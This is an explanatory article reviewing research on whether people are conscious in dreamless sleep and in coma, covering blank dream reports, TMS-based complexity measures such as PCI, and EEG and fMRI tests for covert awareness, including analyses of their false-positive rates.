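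In 2022 Adriana Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues published detailed interviews with 18 people about awareness without an object during sleep. In 12 of the experiences, they identified a phase that people described as "nothingness". People saw nothing and felt no body, but they felt that they were somewhere and knew what was happening as it went on. This is more than pure subjective temporality, since a sense of place and a pleasant mood remained. People who can describe such a state at length may be unusual, and interviews about past episodes depend on memory even more than reports collected by waking sleepers do.

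Mind blanking, in which people report that their mind was blank, is the closest waking state to dreamless sleep, and it is just as hard to interpret. Michalak and colleagues compare the sense of presence they describe to mind blanking.

The comparison is useful because a waking person doesn't have to change states before answering and usually isn't groggy. If people still give blank reports under these conditions, waking up can't be the whole reason for blank reports at night. Stucky's review also provides a rough baseline. People who turned out to be already awake when researchers asked reported no experience 3.6% of the time on average. In the studies that separated the sleep stages, the figure for N2 was ten times as high. So blank reports are much more common from sleep than one would expect if sleepers were as conscious as someone lying awake in bed and remembered their experiences as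 well.

### Telling absence from forgetting

A person who wakes and reports nothing may have had no experience, may have forgotten one, or may have had one too thin to mention. Wong and colleagues wrote after the Dream Catcher experiment that researchers have no reliable test for telling a truly unconscious sleeper from a forgetful one, as long as they have to rely on what people recall. They could still compare what each explanation predicts:

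| Test | If there was no experience | If the sleeper forgot it | If it was too thin to mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake people more gently | Still nothing | More reports of dreams and white dreams | Little change |
| Ask specifically about a sense of presence | Still "no" | Usually "no" | Often "yes" |
| Compare the back of the cortex before waking with its state before dreams | Different | Similar | Unknown |
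| Have trained sleepers signal while asleep | No signal | A signal, then no memory of it | Perhaps a signal, if the sleeper can act at all |

The result on gentler awakenings suggests that some missing dreams were forgotten. The evidence would be stronger if researchers woke the same people both ways, in the same stage of sleep, and compared how often they reported no experience. If those reports stopped becoming rarer as awakenings became gentler, the remaining ones would be better candidates for unconsciousness.

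Asking people whether they felt a sense of presence tests directly for minimal experience, but researchers need to check whether people are inclined to say yes regardless. Researchers could ask the same question after a state in which nobody expects any awareness, or ask people to rate their confidence. Training people to notice such experience might help, although trained meditators may also learn what to report.

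A marker in brain activity can help only if it doesn't depend entirely on the reports it is supposed to correct. Three times in Siclari's real-time test, researchers saw the activity typical of dreams and predicted an experience, but the sleeper didn't report one. These may have been forgotten experiences or wrong predictions, and the recordings don't show which. The case for forgetting would be stronger if the hot zone were active but the frontal activity that goes with recalling a dream's content were missing, as one would expect from an experience that left no memory.

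Another option is to change brain activity during sleep. In one experiment that Stucky discusses, researchers strengthened slow waves by playing sounds to sleepers, and reports of white dreams and of no experience became more common. But stronger slow waves could stop people from having experiences or from storing them. Intervening during sleep can affect both, whereas an alarm comes too late to affect the experience itself.

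Signals sent during sleep avoid more of these problems. Lucid dreamers can move their eyes in an agreed pattern while a recording confirms that they are asleep, and some can clench a fist or change their breathing. If the woman could do this, signaled during NREM sleep, and said half a minute later that she had experienced nothing, she would have forgotten the experience. If she gave no signal, we would learn much less, because a sleeper could be aware of the present moment without remembering that she had agreed to signal.

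## What information does a sleeping brain carry?

Even if the woman gives no signal at 2 a.m., researchers can measure her brain activity, and many of them describe their results in terms of information, a word with several meanings. The connections between her neurons store her address, the plot of her book and the ability to read. Her neurons may be processing information, for example by responding differently to rain and to a car. She may also be having an experience, which would be informative in the sense that it is one of a great many she could have had.

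Stored, processed and experienced information can vary separately, even in someone who is awake. A person knows her address all day but seldom thinks of it. When two colours alternate too fast for her to see the alternation, cells in V1 still follow it. A dream forgotten within seconds is an experience that leaves nothing in storage. Experience can also change while the amounts of stored and processed information stay roughly constant, as when the stripes seen in binocular rivalry switch from horizontal to vertical.

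### Memory through the night

Stored information mostly survives sleep. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded from electrodes in the temporal lobes of 17 epilepsy patients. They showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures to find concept cells, neurons that fire for one person or thing, whether the patient sees its picture or reads its name. Then they made up a story from up to 12 of the pictures that had made a cell fire. The patients learned the story in the evening and retold it six times. On average, they recalled 98.7% of the items correctly on the last retelling and 93.9% the next morning.

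Overnight, the researchers tracked 1,415 signals from single neurons or small groups of them. During slow-wave sleep, concept cells for items in the story tended to fire together. The correlation between two cells' activity is 1 if they rise and fall in step and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.04 for pairs of concept cells in the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories, and 0.02 for pairs of equally active cells that responded to none of the pictures. During ripples, which are very brief bursts of fast activity, the averages were 0.18 and 0.04. Only 13 pairs of concept cells contributed to the ripple result, so its exact size is uncertain.

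In rats, place cells that fire one after another as the animal runs along a path tend to reactivate in the same order during sleep, which researchers call replay. The patients' cells did not replay the story in this way. During slow-wave sleep, 28 pairs of cells in the hippocampus had a clear firing order, which matched the story in 11 pairs, compared with 14 expected by chance. Niediek and colleagues suggest that place cells already have a preferred firing order before a rat explores somewhere new, and come to represent locations that fit that order. Human concept cells already stand for particular people or things, so their firing order can't be adapted to each new story.

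Reactivation doesn't show that the patients were dreaming about the story. In awake people, concept cells typically fire 300 to 400 milliseconds after a picture appears, which Niediek and colleagues take to be after conscious recognition. If so, the firing follows the experience rather than producing it, and could occur in sleep without any experience.

Researchers can also influence this process from outside through targeted memory reactivation, in which they teach people something while a particular sound or smell is present, then present the same cue while those people sleep. Türker, Munoz Musat and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli reveal transient periods*, summarize earlier findings that such cues improve later recall. Sleepers can also store new information. In *Episodic long-term memory formation during slow-wave sleep*, researchers played sleeping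 people invented words together with real words as their "translations". When the words were timed to the troughs of slow waves, people did better than chance on a later test of the pairs. Their sleeping brains must have processed the meaning of each real word and linked it to the sound of the invented one.

### Classifying words while asleep

Further evidence that sleepers process meaning comes from experiments in which people do a task while falling asleep. In *Inducing Task-Relevant Responses to Speech in the Sleeping Brain* (2014), Kouider, Andrillon and colleagues played a word every six to nine seconds to 18 people lying back in a dark room. The participants pressed a button with one hand for animals and with the other for objects. Once the participants were asleep, the researchers switched to 48 new words. The sleepers' hands stayed still, but the EEG showed the slight imbalance between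 the two sides of the motor cortex that normally precedes a hand movement, and it favoured the correct hand. Since the sleepers hadn't heard these words earlier in the experiment, the response must have depended on the words' meaning.

These sleepers were drifting between N1 and N2, and some may have been half awake. In a second experiment, 18 people sorted real words from invented ones, and the new list began only after N2 had started. The EEG again favoured the correct hand, but the signal peaked about five seconds after the word, compared with a little over one second when people were awake. Right after the nap, people recognized 81.5% of the words they had heard while awake, and their accuracy for words played during sleep was 51.2%, about chance. Kouider and colleagues concluded that the processing was unconscious. But a recognition test measures memory, and someone who heard a word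 consciously and then forgot it would also have to guess.

Türker and colleagues wanted sleepers to respond with visible movements. They chose the face because it loses less muscle tone in sleep than the arms and legs do, and asked people to smile three times for a real word and frown three times for an invented one, or the reverse. They analysed naps by 21 healthy volunteers and 27 people with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleepiness and, in many patients, frequent lucid dreams. One-minute periods with words alternated with one-minute periods without them. They discarded any trial in which the EEG showed even a brief arousal.

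| State | Healthy: words with a response | Healthy: accuracy | Narcolepsy: words with a response | Narcolepsy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 78.8% | 94.2% | 86.1% | 87.9% |
| N1 | 22.2% | 83.3% | 64.2% | 84.1% |
| N2 | 4.7% | 84.5% | 20.3% | 71.8% |
| N3 | 0.2% | not tested | 5.7% | not tested |
| REM, not lucid | 6.5% | too few responses | 34.2% | 73.4% |
| REM, lucid | no lucid dreams | no lucid dreams | 52.7% | 65% |

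The accuracy figures are medians for people who responded at least three times, which only ten healthy volunteers did in N2. People also occasionally made the movements when there was no word to respond to. Healthy volunteers in N2 did this 1.9% of the time, which means they genuinely responded to words less than 3% of the time. But the responses were far too accurate to be random twitches.

It is less clear whether the responders were conscious. The lucid dreamers probably were, since people remembered doing the task after 76% of the lucid naps in which they had responded. After other naps with a response, people with narcolepsy remembered it only 15.5% of the time, and no healthy volunteer did. Türker and colleagues still think that these responders were conscious, but too briefly to form a memory. In the second before a word that drew a response, the EEG was faster and more varied than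 before other words, and resembled that of lucid dreamers. Smiling or frowning three times is also unlikely to be automatic, and people took well over a second to do it, compared with about a fifth of a second for automatic responses.

The unusual movement is weak evidence of consciousness, because practice can make a task automatic. The volunteers practised for ten minutes and kept doing the task as they fell asleep, and Kouider and colleagues used the same approach for this reason. Long response times are also ambiguous, because unconscious processing may be slower in sleep. The brain activity before a response is better evidence, but it shows that the sleeper's brain was in a favourable state, not that the sleeper consciously heard the word.

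Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How sleeping minds decide*, reanalysed the same data with several members of the original team. They used a model of decision-making in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. In N1, people handled real words as well as they did when awake but did worse with invented ones. In lucid REM sleep, evidence accumulated more slowly and people needed more of it before they responded. In N2 and ordinary REM sleep, Xia and colleagues found no difference between real and invented words in speed, accuracy or any feature of the model. They suggest that these responses were automatic, but concede that there were few trials.

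This doesn't explain the accuracy that the original team found. If sleepers smile for real words and frown for invented ones more often than expected by chance, their brains are distinguishing the two, even if they do so equally fast and well for both kinds. The original analysis also found slower responses to invented words in every sleep stage it tested. Xia and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that people make decisions in N2 as they do when awake, but it gives little information about whether the sleepers were conscious.

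The sleeping brain often responds to sounds. Ameen, Heib and colleagues (2022), in *The Brain Selectively Tunes to Unfamiliar Voices during Sleep*, played names to 17 sleepers and found that their brains responded selectively to unfamiliar voices in NREM sleep. In *Multisensory integration in peripersonal space indexes consciousness states in sleep*, sounds and touches produced brain responses in both dreaming and dreamless sleep, but a fast rhythm that reflects how the brain combines sounds near the body with touches on it was present only when people were dreaming. If this result holds up, the brain may still receive signals when dreaming stops but combine them differently.

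### Why capacity may shrink in deep sleep

A bit is the amount of information needed to decide between two equally likely options. Suppose a network has 20 units, each on half the time and off half the time. If the units switch independently, the network has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely states, and finding out which one it is in gives 20 bits. If a slow wave locks the units together, so that they are either all on or all off, the network has only two states, or 1 bit. If the slow waves are more local and lock the units into four independent groups of five, there are 2⁴ = 16 states, or 4 bits.

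The wiring is the same in all three cases, so whatever it stores is still there. This is one way the woman's brain could keep everything she knows while losing much of its ability to use it.

How much information a state carries also depends on how many other states the network could have been in. If all 20 units are off, this rules out more than a million other states in the independent network but only one in the locked network.

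Having many possible states isn't enough for consciousness. Twenty coins tossed in 20 different houses have 2²⁰ joint outcomes, but no coin affects any other. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, set two requirements: a very large repertoire of possible experiences, and the unity of each one. The coins have variety but no unity, while units locked together act as one but have almost no variety. For sleep, Tononi therefore asks whether the parts of the cortex can still affect each other in many different ways.

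### What happens to a magnetic pulse

In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005), Marcello Massimini and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that makes the neurons beneath it fire. They aimed the pulses at the premotor area, towards the front of the brain, and recorded the response with EEG. In people who were awake, the pulse produced a response there after about 15 milliseconds, then waves that travelled to connected areas several centimetres away. In NREM sleep, the first response was stronger but died out quickly and stayed near where it had started.

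The cortex therefore still responded in sleep but lost the ability to pass activity on. Measuring spontaneous activity alone wouldn't have shown this as clearly, because two areas can be active together without affecting each other. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* adds that similar patterns of neural activity can occur in conscious and unconscious conditions, and that a pulse can reveal differences in how the activity spreads.

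The perturbational complexity index (PCI) turns the response to a pulse into a single number. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* sets out the main steps, which work like this:

1. **Pulse.** The researchers stimulate one spot on the cortex many times, so that they can average away activity unrelated to the pulse.
2. **EEG response.** About 60 electrodes record the 300 milliseconds after each pulse.
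3. **Binary matrix.** A model estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signal. The researchers fill in a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment, writing 1 where the pulse had a statistically significant effect and 0 elsewhere.
4. **Compression.** A Lempel–Ziv algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, measures how many distinct patterns the grid contains.
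5. **Normalization.** The researchers divide the result by what they would expect from a random grid with the same proportion of 1s, so that a response doesn't score higher just because it is larger.

In step 4, the algorithm reads along a sequence and starts a new piece whenever it reaches something it couldn't copy from earlier in the sequence. It splits 0101010101010101 into three pieces, which are 0, 1, and a long remainder that repeats what came before. It splits 0001101001000101, a sequence of the same length, into six, which are 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. A response that stays in one place gives a grid of mostly 0s, which compresses well. A response that spreads everywhere but is uniform also compresses well. PCI is high only when the response is both widespread and varied, which roughly corresponds to Tononi's two requirements.

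In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), Silvia Casarotto and colleagues calibrated the perturbational complexity index (PCI) on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. They included healthy volunteers, tested awake, asleep or under anaesthetic, and people with brain injuries who could communicate. PCI was high when people were awake, in REM sleep or under ketamine, an anaesthetic that leaves people unresponsive but often gives them vivid dreams. It was low in NREM sleep and under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, when people reported nothing afterwards. A cut-off of 0.31 separated these two sets of conditions very accurately.

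Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cut-off to patients who couldn't report anything. PCI was above it in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients and in 9 of 43 patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. The researchers think these nine may have had a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour didn't reveal. The low scores of other unresponsive patients may have a similar cause to low scores in sleep. Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018) found, in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, that cortical cells in such patients fall silent as they do during slow waves, which disrupts the response to the pulse.

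PCI has practical limits. According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 review by an international group of experts, changing one step in EEG processing can markedly alter the response to a pulse. The review also cites evidence that researchers need at least 60 pulses for a minimally reliable response, which takes two minutes at one pulse every two seconds. PCI therefore describes a brain's condition over some minutes, far longer than any proposed length for an observer-moment, and a short experience during that time might not affect the index.

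### Calibrating a measure on states that may not be unconscious

To set a cut-off, researchers need examples of people who are unconscious. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, reviewed 182 studies that used PCI or other measures of complexity in sleep, anaesthesia, brain injury and other conditions. Every study that compared conscious with unconscious states found lower complexity in the unconscious ones. But Sarasso and colleagues count consciousness as absent when people give no report, immediate or delayed, and show no reliable behavioural sign of it. The studies therefore show that complexity is lower when people neither respond nor report anything. They don't establish whether people have any experience at those times, which is the question the measure is meant to help answer.

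People who report no experience may still have been conscious. When Michalak and colleagues asked people who reported no experience on waking from N2 sleep whether they had felt present, about half said yes. When doctors use a cuff to keep the muscle relaxant out of one forearm during surgery, some anaesthetized patients squeeze a hand on request and remember nothing later. Propofol, one of the drugs used to calibrate PCI, interferes with memory. If some of the supposedly unconscious people had experiences and forgot them, then the PCI cutoff of 0.31 separates people who report an experience from people who report none, and some conscious states fall below it.

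The objection is weaker against high scores. People under ketamine look as unresponsive as people under propofol, but their PCI is high and many of them describe dreams when they wake. If PCI merely tracked responsiveness, it would have been low under ketamine too. So a high score in an unresponsive patient is fairly good evidence of a capacity for consciousness, while a low score shows only that the patient's brain responds like the brains of people who later report nothing.

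Researchers could reduce the circularity by measuring PCI in people in the same stage of sleep, then waking them and asking what they experienced. Sleepers describe an experience after about half of awakenings from N3, when the response to a pulse should be at its simplest. If their PCI were below 0.31 shortly before these awakenings, a low score could not show that the woman was unconscious at 2 a.m. If PCI were higher before reports of experience than before reports of none, that would support the index without relying on comparisons between drugs or stages. Some sleepers may forget their experiences, which would make such a difference harder to find.

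### Does more information mean more content?

Some researchers go further and expect the amount of information in brain activity to indicate how rich an experience is. According to the "entropic brain hypothesis", the richer the experience, the higher the entropy of spontaneous brain activity, at least within limits. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. In the example above, the independent network has an entropy of 20 bits and the locked one has an entropy of 1 bit. Mago, Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2026), in *The Complex Brain Hypothesis*, set out the reasoning behind the idea:

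1. Experience has informational content. For example, seeing that a coin has landed heads and not tails involves at least one bit.
2. Richer experiences have more of this content.
3. Information processing in the brain goes with the informational content of experience.
4. So richer experiences should go with higher entropy in brain activity.

This fits the low entropy of deep sleep and the raised entropy of people who have taken LSD or psilocybin, who report abundant vivid content. But several studies have found raised entropy in experienced meditators during deep absorption, when they report very little content. There is tentative evidence of the same pattern with the drug 5-MeO-DMT. Mago and colleagues call such states minimal phenomenal experiences and the mismatch the entropy–content conundrum.

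Even if every rich experience requires high entropy, high entropy could occur without a rich experience. Each frame of television static, for example, is unpredictable and takes more bits to store than a picture of a face, but a viewer sees much the same thing from one frame to the next.

Mago and colleagues propose that richness goes with complexity instead. They don't mean the complexity that PCI measures. They treat the brain as holding a model of the world that assigns probabilities to different interpretations, and they define complexity as the distance between those probabilities before and after sensory evidence comes in. If P is the probability of an interpretation beforehand and Q is its probability afterwards, one adds up Q × log₂(Q/P) over all the interpretations. Here are two made-up cases with four interpretations each:

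| | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Entropy after | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence has no effect | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Evidence has a large effect | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 1.9 bits | 1.1 bits |

The two cases have almost the same entropy but very different complexity. On this account, the first case is like deep absorption, in which the brain gives little weight to sensory signals and its model does not change. The second is like a psychedelic experience, in which the brain treats small fluctuations as meaningful and keeps revising its model to explain them.

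When the probabilities start out equal, entropy and complexity always add up to the same total (2 bits in this example), so one can rise only if the other falls. This is a difficulty for Mago and colleagues, who think that psychedelics loosen people's prior beliefs, which brings the probabilities closer to equal. Their account therefore works only if sensory signals still shift the brain's model a long way. They think this happens, but a person's prior beliefs are much harder to measure than the entropy of an EEG.

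Tononi's approach suggests a different answer to the puzzle. If an experience is informative because it rules out alternatives, it can carry a lot of information while containing very little. A person looking at a clear blue sky sees almost nothing in it, but the experience differs from every other they could have had. The 20 independent units carry 20 bits when all are off, just as in any other state. On this view, entropy reflects how many states are available to the brain, not how much the current one contains, so raised entropy in a nearly contentless state is not paradoxical.

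Magnetic pulses could help test the Complex Brain Hypothesis, because Mago and colleagues expect the two kinds of high-entropy state to respond differently to disturbance. They describe the psychedelic state as very sensitive to disturbance, whereas the brain under 5-MeO-DMT can settle into a uniform state that resists it. If an absorbed meditator's response were simple enough to fall below the PCI cut-off of 0.31, the meditator would be classified as unconscious despite being awake and able to describe the experience afterwards.

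## What goes on in the brains of comatose and unresponsive patients?

Researchers can wake a sleeper and ask what was going through her mind, but they can't do this with a patient in a coma. They can still play sounds to her, speak to her and give her instructions while recording her brain activity. Some brain responses need only a working auditory system, while others are hard to explain unless the patient understood what she heard and acted on it, even if only by imagining an action.

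### Tones and sentences

In the simplest test, a comatose patient hears a repeated tone, with an occasional tone that is longer or higher. In healthy listeners, the EEG dips slightly between about a tenth and a quarter of a second after the odd tone. This dip, called the mismatch negativity, appears even when people are reading and ignoring the tones. Comatose patients who show it are much more likely to wake up than those who don't. But many patients without it also wake up, so its absence tells doctors little.

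The brain can produce this dip without the patient consciously hearing anything, because neither of the two proposed mechanisms requires experience. In one, cells that respond to the usual tone tire as it repeats, while the odd tone reaches cells that are still fresh. In the other, the brain compares each tone with a stored trace of the earlier ones. Researchers disagree about how much each mechanism contributes.

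A harder test uses groups of five tones. When the usual group ends with a different tone, a group of five identical tones is the odd one out, and the brain has to track a pattern over several seconds to detect it. In awake people, the late response to an odd group appears only if they notice the pattern, so some researchers proposed this response as a sign of consciousness. In 2015 Athina Tzovara and colleagues gave the test to 24 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. A computer program could tell the odd groups from the usual ones in the EEGs of 10 patients, five of whom were sedated and mildly cooled. Tzovara's team concluded that the brain can detect such patterns unconsciously, though supporters of the test disputed the analysis.

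Speech provides a similar test. If a computer voice says four words a second, with every two words making a phrase and every four making a sentence, the sound itself has only the rhythm of the words. An EEG rhythm of one or two cycles per second in time with the speech must then come from the brain grouping the words. In 2021 Rodika Sokoliuk and colleagues played such speech to 28 patients with traumatic brain injuries who were off sedation but didn't follow commands. The more closely a patient's EEG tracked the phrases and sentences, the better the patient had recovered three and six months later, although the researchers could follow up only 17 patients at three months and 16 at six.

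The review *Diagnostic Developments in Differentiating Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome and the Minimally Conscious State* describes an fMRI study in which patients heard their own names. Later stages of the auditory system responded in all four minimally conscious patients and in two of the seven with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Only those two of the seven later improved.

These responses show that sound still reaches the cortex and that parts of the cortex still work together. A patient whose brain can do this has probably suffered less damage, so she can be expected to recover better whether or not she is conscious at the time. Grouping words into phrases requires knowing a language, but so does sorting words into animals and objects, which Kouider's sleepers did without later remembering the words. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* therefore recommends a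 separate category for patients whose brains process language but who show no evidence of doing so consciously.

### Imagining tennis

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in unresponsive wakefulness for five months after a severe head injury. They repeatedly asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then relax. At other times they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that researchers could not distinguish her brain activity in either task from that of healthy volunteers.

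Her brain activity lasted until the researchers told her to relax, whereas automatic responses to words usually fade within a few seconds. This is evidence against critics' suggestion that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically. *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*, a review, reports that imagining tennis and imagining a walk through a house are useful for testing such patients because they produce more distinct patterns than imagining faces or a song.

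In a 2010 study, Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues gave the same tasks to 54 patients, 23 diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome and 31 diagnosed as minimally conscious. Five patients, four of them from the unresponsive group, produced the right brain activity on request, as did all 16 healthy volunteers. When the team examined the five patients again at the bedside, they found small signs of awareness in three, so some later accounts count only two of the five as truly unresponsive.

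The researchers then asked one man yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father had a particular name. They told him to imagine tennis for one answer and his house for the other. His brain activity matched the correct answer to five of the six questions, and on the last one he showed no clear activity of either kind. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. Nobody could communicate with him at the bedside, either before or after the experiment.

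Most patients who follow commands in a scanner don't go on to answer questions there. *The dissociation between command following and communication in disorders of consciousness* investigates this gap in healthy people. To answer a question, a patient has to understand it, recall the answer and remember which kind of imagining stands for that answer. A patient whose brain activity shows that she follows commands, but whose behaviour doesn't, has cognitive motor dissociation.

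### From single cases to hundreds

The early patients had mostly been unresponsive for months or years. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury* describes a 2019 study of 104 patients in intensive care, led by the neurologist Jan Claassen. The patients heard recorded instructions through headphones to keep opening and closing a hand, then to stop. A program compared the EEG after "keep opening" with the EEG after "stop" and found a reliable difference in 16 patients (15%), typically within four days of their injury.

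Half of those 16 were following spoken commands by the time they left hospital, compared with 26% of the others. A year later, 44% of them could look after themselves for at least eight hours a day, compared with 14% of the others. In a commentary on the study, the neurologist Forgacs points out that patients' results were very inconsistent. Among the four patients with more than three recordings each, the number of positive recordings was 1 of 8, 2 of 8, 1 of 5 and 2 of 5. This could mean that awareness comes and goes, that sedation varied, or that some of the positive results were due to chance. Forgacs estimates that as many as five patients could have been false positives. Some patients in the study were in a coma, some had unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, and some were minimally conscious but didn't follow commands.

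The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson et al., 2024), pooled test results from 353 adults at six centres in Europe and the United States. Patients had fMRI, EEG or, in about a third of cases, both.

| Group | Followed commands on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|
| Coma or unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | 28 of 140 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, no command-following at the bedside | 32 of 101 (32%) |
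| Followed commands or spoke at the bedside | 43 of 112 (38%) |
| Healthy volunteers, in the centres' own trials of the methods | 70–100% |

The often-quoted figure of one in four combines the top two rows (60 of 241). Among patients whose behaviour suggests no awareness, the figure is one in five. Bodien and colleagues grouped coma with unresponsive wakefulness, so their results don't give a rate for coma alone. The trials in healthy people were also small, with 5 to 16 participants each.

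The rate of positive results varied a lot with how researchers tested people and what had injured them. Among the 241, 46% of those who had both fMRI and EEG were positive, compared with 18% of those who had only fMRI and 13% of those who had only EEG. The rate was 36% after head injuries and 9% after cardiac arrest, which starves the whole brain of oxygen. Across the six centres it ranged from 2% to 45%. In patients who had both tests, fMRI and EEG agreed barely more often than chance. This may be because patients' awareness fluctuated between the tests, because the tests measure different things, or because the tests are unreliable, in which case using two would also produce more positives than using one.

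Some patients who appear unable to move may be making movements too small for anyone to see. Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025), in *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, filmed 37 patients who had arrived at the hospital in a coma, and tracked individual pores on their faces while a recording told the patients to open their eyes, smile or stick out their tongue. The program detected eye movements after the command in 30 of the 36 patients with usable videos, on average 4.1 days before doctors noticed the patients opening their eyes. A patient counted as responsive if she moved on three tries out of ten, which someone whose face moves often could do by chance. But a second program correctly identified "open your eyes" from the movement 81% of the time, so the movements partly depended on the command. Eyes can also open in response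 to a voice without any understanding of the words, so the mouth movements, which the team found in 16 of 17 patients, are better evidence of understanding. Some of these patients were probably no longer in a coma when the mouth movements were detected.

### Testing the tests

An analysis that looks for a difference between "imagine moving your hand" and "rest" will sometimes find one by chance. To measure how often, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings of people who had received no commands. They analyzed these recordings as if the instructions had been given at the times used in each original experiment, so any finding that a person had followed the commands was false.

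Gorenshtein and colleagues used recordings from 974 hospital patients, most of whom had been awake or asleep during a routine EEG, then repeated the analysis on 730 new patients. Seven of the ten analyses called between 0% and 6.9% of the first group positive, close to the 5% false-positive rate that researchers usually tolerate, but the other three did much worse. They also ran the analyses on recordings of 544 patients in a coma, made about 24 hours after cardiac arrest, and on white noise, a random signal that does not come from a brain.

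| Analysis | Ordinary hospital EEG | Coma after cardiac arrest | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfine 2011: compares brain rhythms during imagery and rest | 23.3% | 11.5% | 0% |
| du Bois 2026: selects patients for training with a brain–computer interface | 22.2% | 27.3% | 38.4% |
| Guger 2018: looks for a response to touches the patient is counting | 13.8% | 14.0% | 15.2% |

In 83 of the comatose patients, the EEG was suppressed, meaning it showed very little activity. Yet 29 of these patients tested positive in the du Bois analysis, which is particularly hard to reconcile with covert awareness.

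Each analysis failed for its own reason. In the Guger test, a program tries to work out which of eight places a patient is attending to, and the patient passes if more than 23% of ten predictions are right. Three correct predictions are enough. A program that guesses has a 1 in 8 chance each time, so if the predictions are independent, its chance of getting at least three right is:

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ − 10 × (1/8) × (7/8)⁹ − 45 × (1/8)² × (7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.12

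Repeating the test makes this worse. A 12% chance of passing each run gives a 59% chance of passing at least once in seven runs. When Gorenshtein and colleagues did seven runs on the same 639 patients, 62.9% passed at least once. This is a problem because guidelines rightly recommend repeated testing, since patients' condition fluctuates.

The du Bois analysis tries many settings and time points and keeps the best result. It also compares the peak of a long task period with the peak of a short rest period, and the longer period has more chances to produce a high peak, even in noise. When Gorenshtein and colleagues also required the check against chance reported in the original publication, the rate in coma fell from 27.3% to 1.0%.

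The Goldfine analysis treats several measurements taken during the same command as independent evidence. Measurements taken close together tend to agree, so the true margin of error was about twice as wide as the analysis assumed. Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this by treating each command as a single piece of evidence. They fixed the correction in advance and tried it on new recordings. Only 0.8% of hospital patients and 2.4% of comatose patients then tested positive. The corrected analysis still detected imagery in 93.4% of sessions with stroke patients, who alternated between imagining movements and resting. It mostly failed to distinguish imagining the left hand from imagining the right, so it may detect a patient's effort to do some task rather than what the patient imagines.

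These rates come from versions of the analyses that Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt from published descriptions and code, and a second, independently written version gave different results. For the du Bois analysis, one version classified 96.0% of a sample as positive and the other 26.5%. The patients in the original studies also heard real commands, so the false-positive rates don't show that any particular patient was unaware, but some of the original findings look less secure. Gorenshtein's version of Claassen's analysis classified 6.9% of the first group and 3.4% of the second as positive. At those rates, roughly four to seven of Claassen's 104 patients would have tested positive without following any command, which is fewer than half of the 16 who did test positive. Bodien and colleagues list the Goldfine analysis among the EEG methods that their centres had tried on healthy people,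 but don't report how many positive results came from it. Eleven of their 60 positive patients were tested only with fMRI, which Gorenshtein's results don't affect.

The link with recovery doesn't show that the positive results are genuine either. The Goldfine analysis produced false positives more often when the strength of an artificial EEG signal fluctuated more, and its false positives were twice as common in ordinary hospital patients as in comatose ones. A less damaged brain may produce an EEG that fluctuates more, which may in turn produce more false positives. If so, even a false positive could predict recovery.

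### A name without a test

Specialists have agreed on the term "covert awareness" for these patients, but not on how to identify them. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports a Delphi survey, in which experts rate statements, see a summary of everyone's ratings and then rate them again. Ninety-six experts took part, 75 completed both rounds, and by the end 87% favoured the term. The accompanying definition covers patients who can't communicate in words or gestures but "may be able to use their residual cognitive capabilities" to follow commands or communicate by changing their brain activity.

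The term "cognitive motor dissociation" won less support. Some experts objected that it suggests the patient's cognition is intact, which nobody knows, and that it could also describe a fully conscious person paralysed by illness. Most critics of another term, "non-behavioural minimally conscious state", objected that patients can qualify through passive tests, such as listening to speech, which might produce false positives.

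The definition describes something a patient can do with her brain activity, but the preferred name also implies that she is aware. The term "cognitive motor dissociation" doesn't imply awareness, which has to be argued for separately. The survey didn't ask experts to choose a test or an acceptable false-positive rate, and only 28% of them used tests with commands in their own work.

### When a patient fails the test

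In Bodien's study, 69 of the 112 patients who could follow commands or speak at the bedside showed no sign of following commands on fMRI or EEG. In some of the centres' trials, up to 30% of healthy volunteers also failed to show it. The tasks are demanding. Scientific American's *1 in 4 Unresponsive People with Brain Injuries May Be Conscious* reports that patients had to keep responding for 15 to 30 seconds at a time over six to eight sessions. Nicholas Schiff, who led the study with Bodien, had tried the task in a scanner and found it hard. In another study, a woman who had failed the test recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

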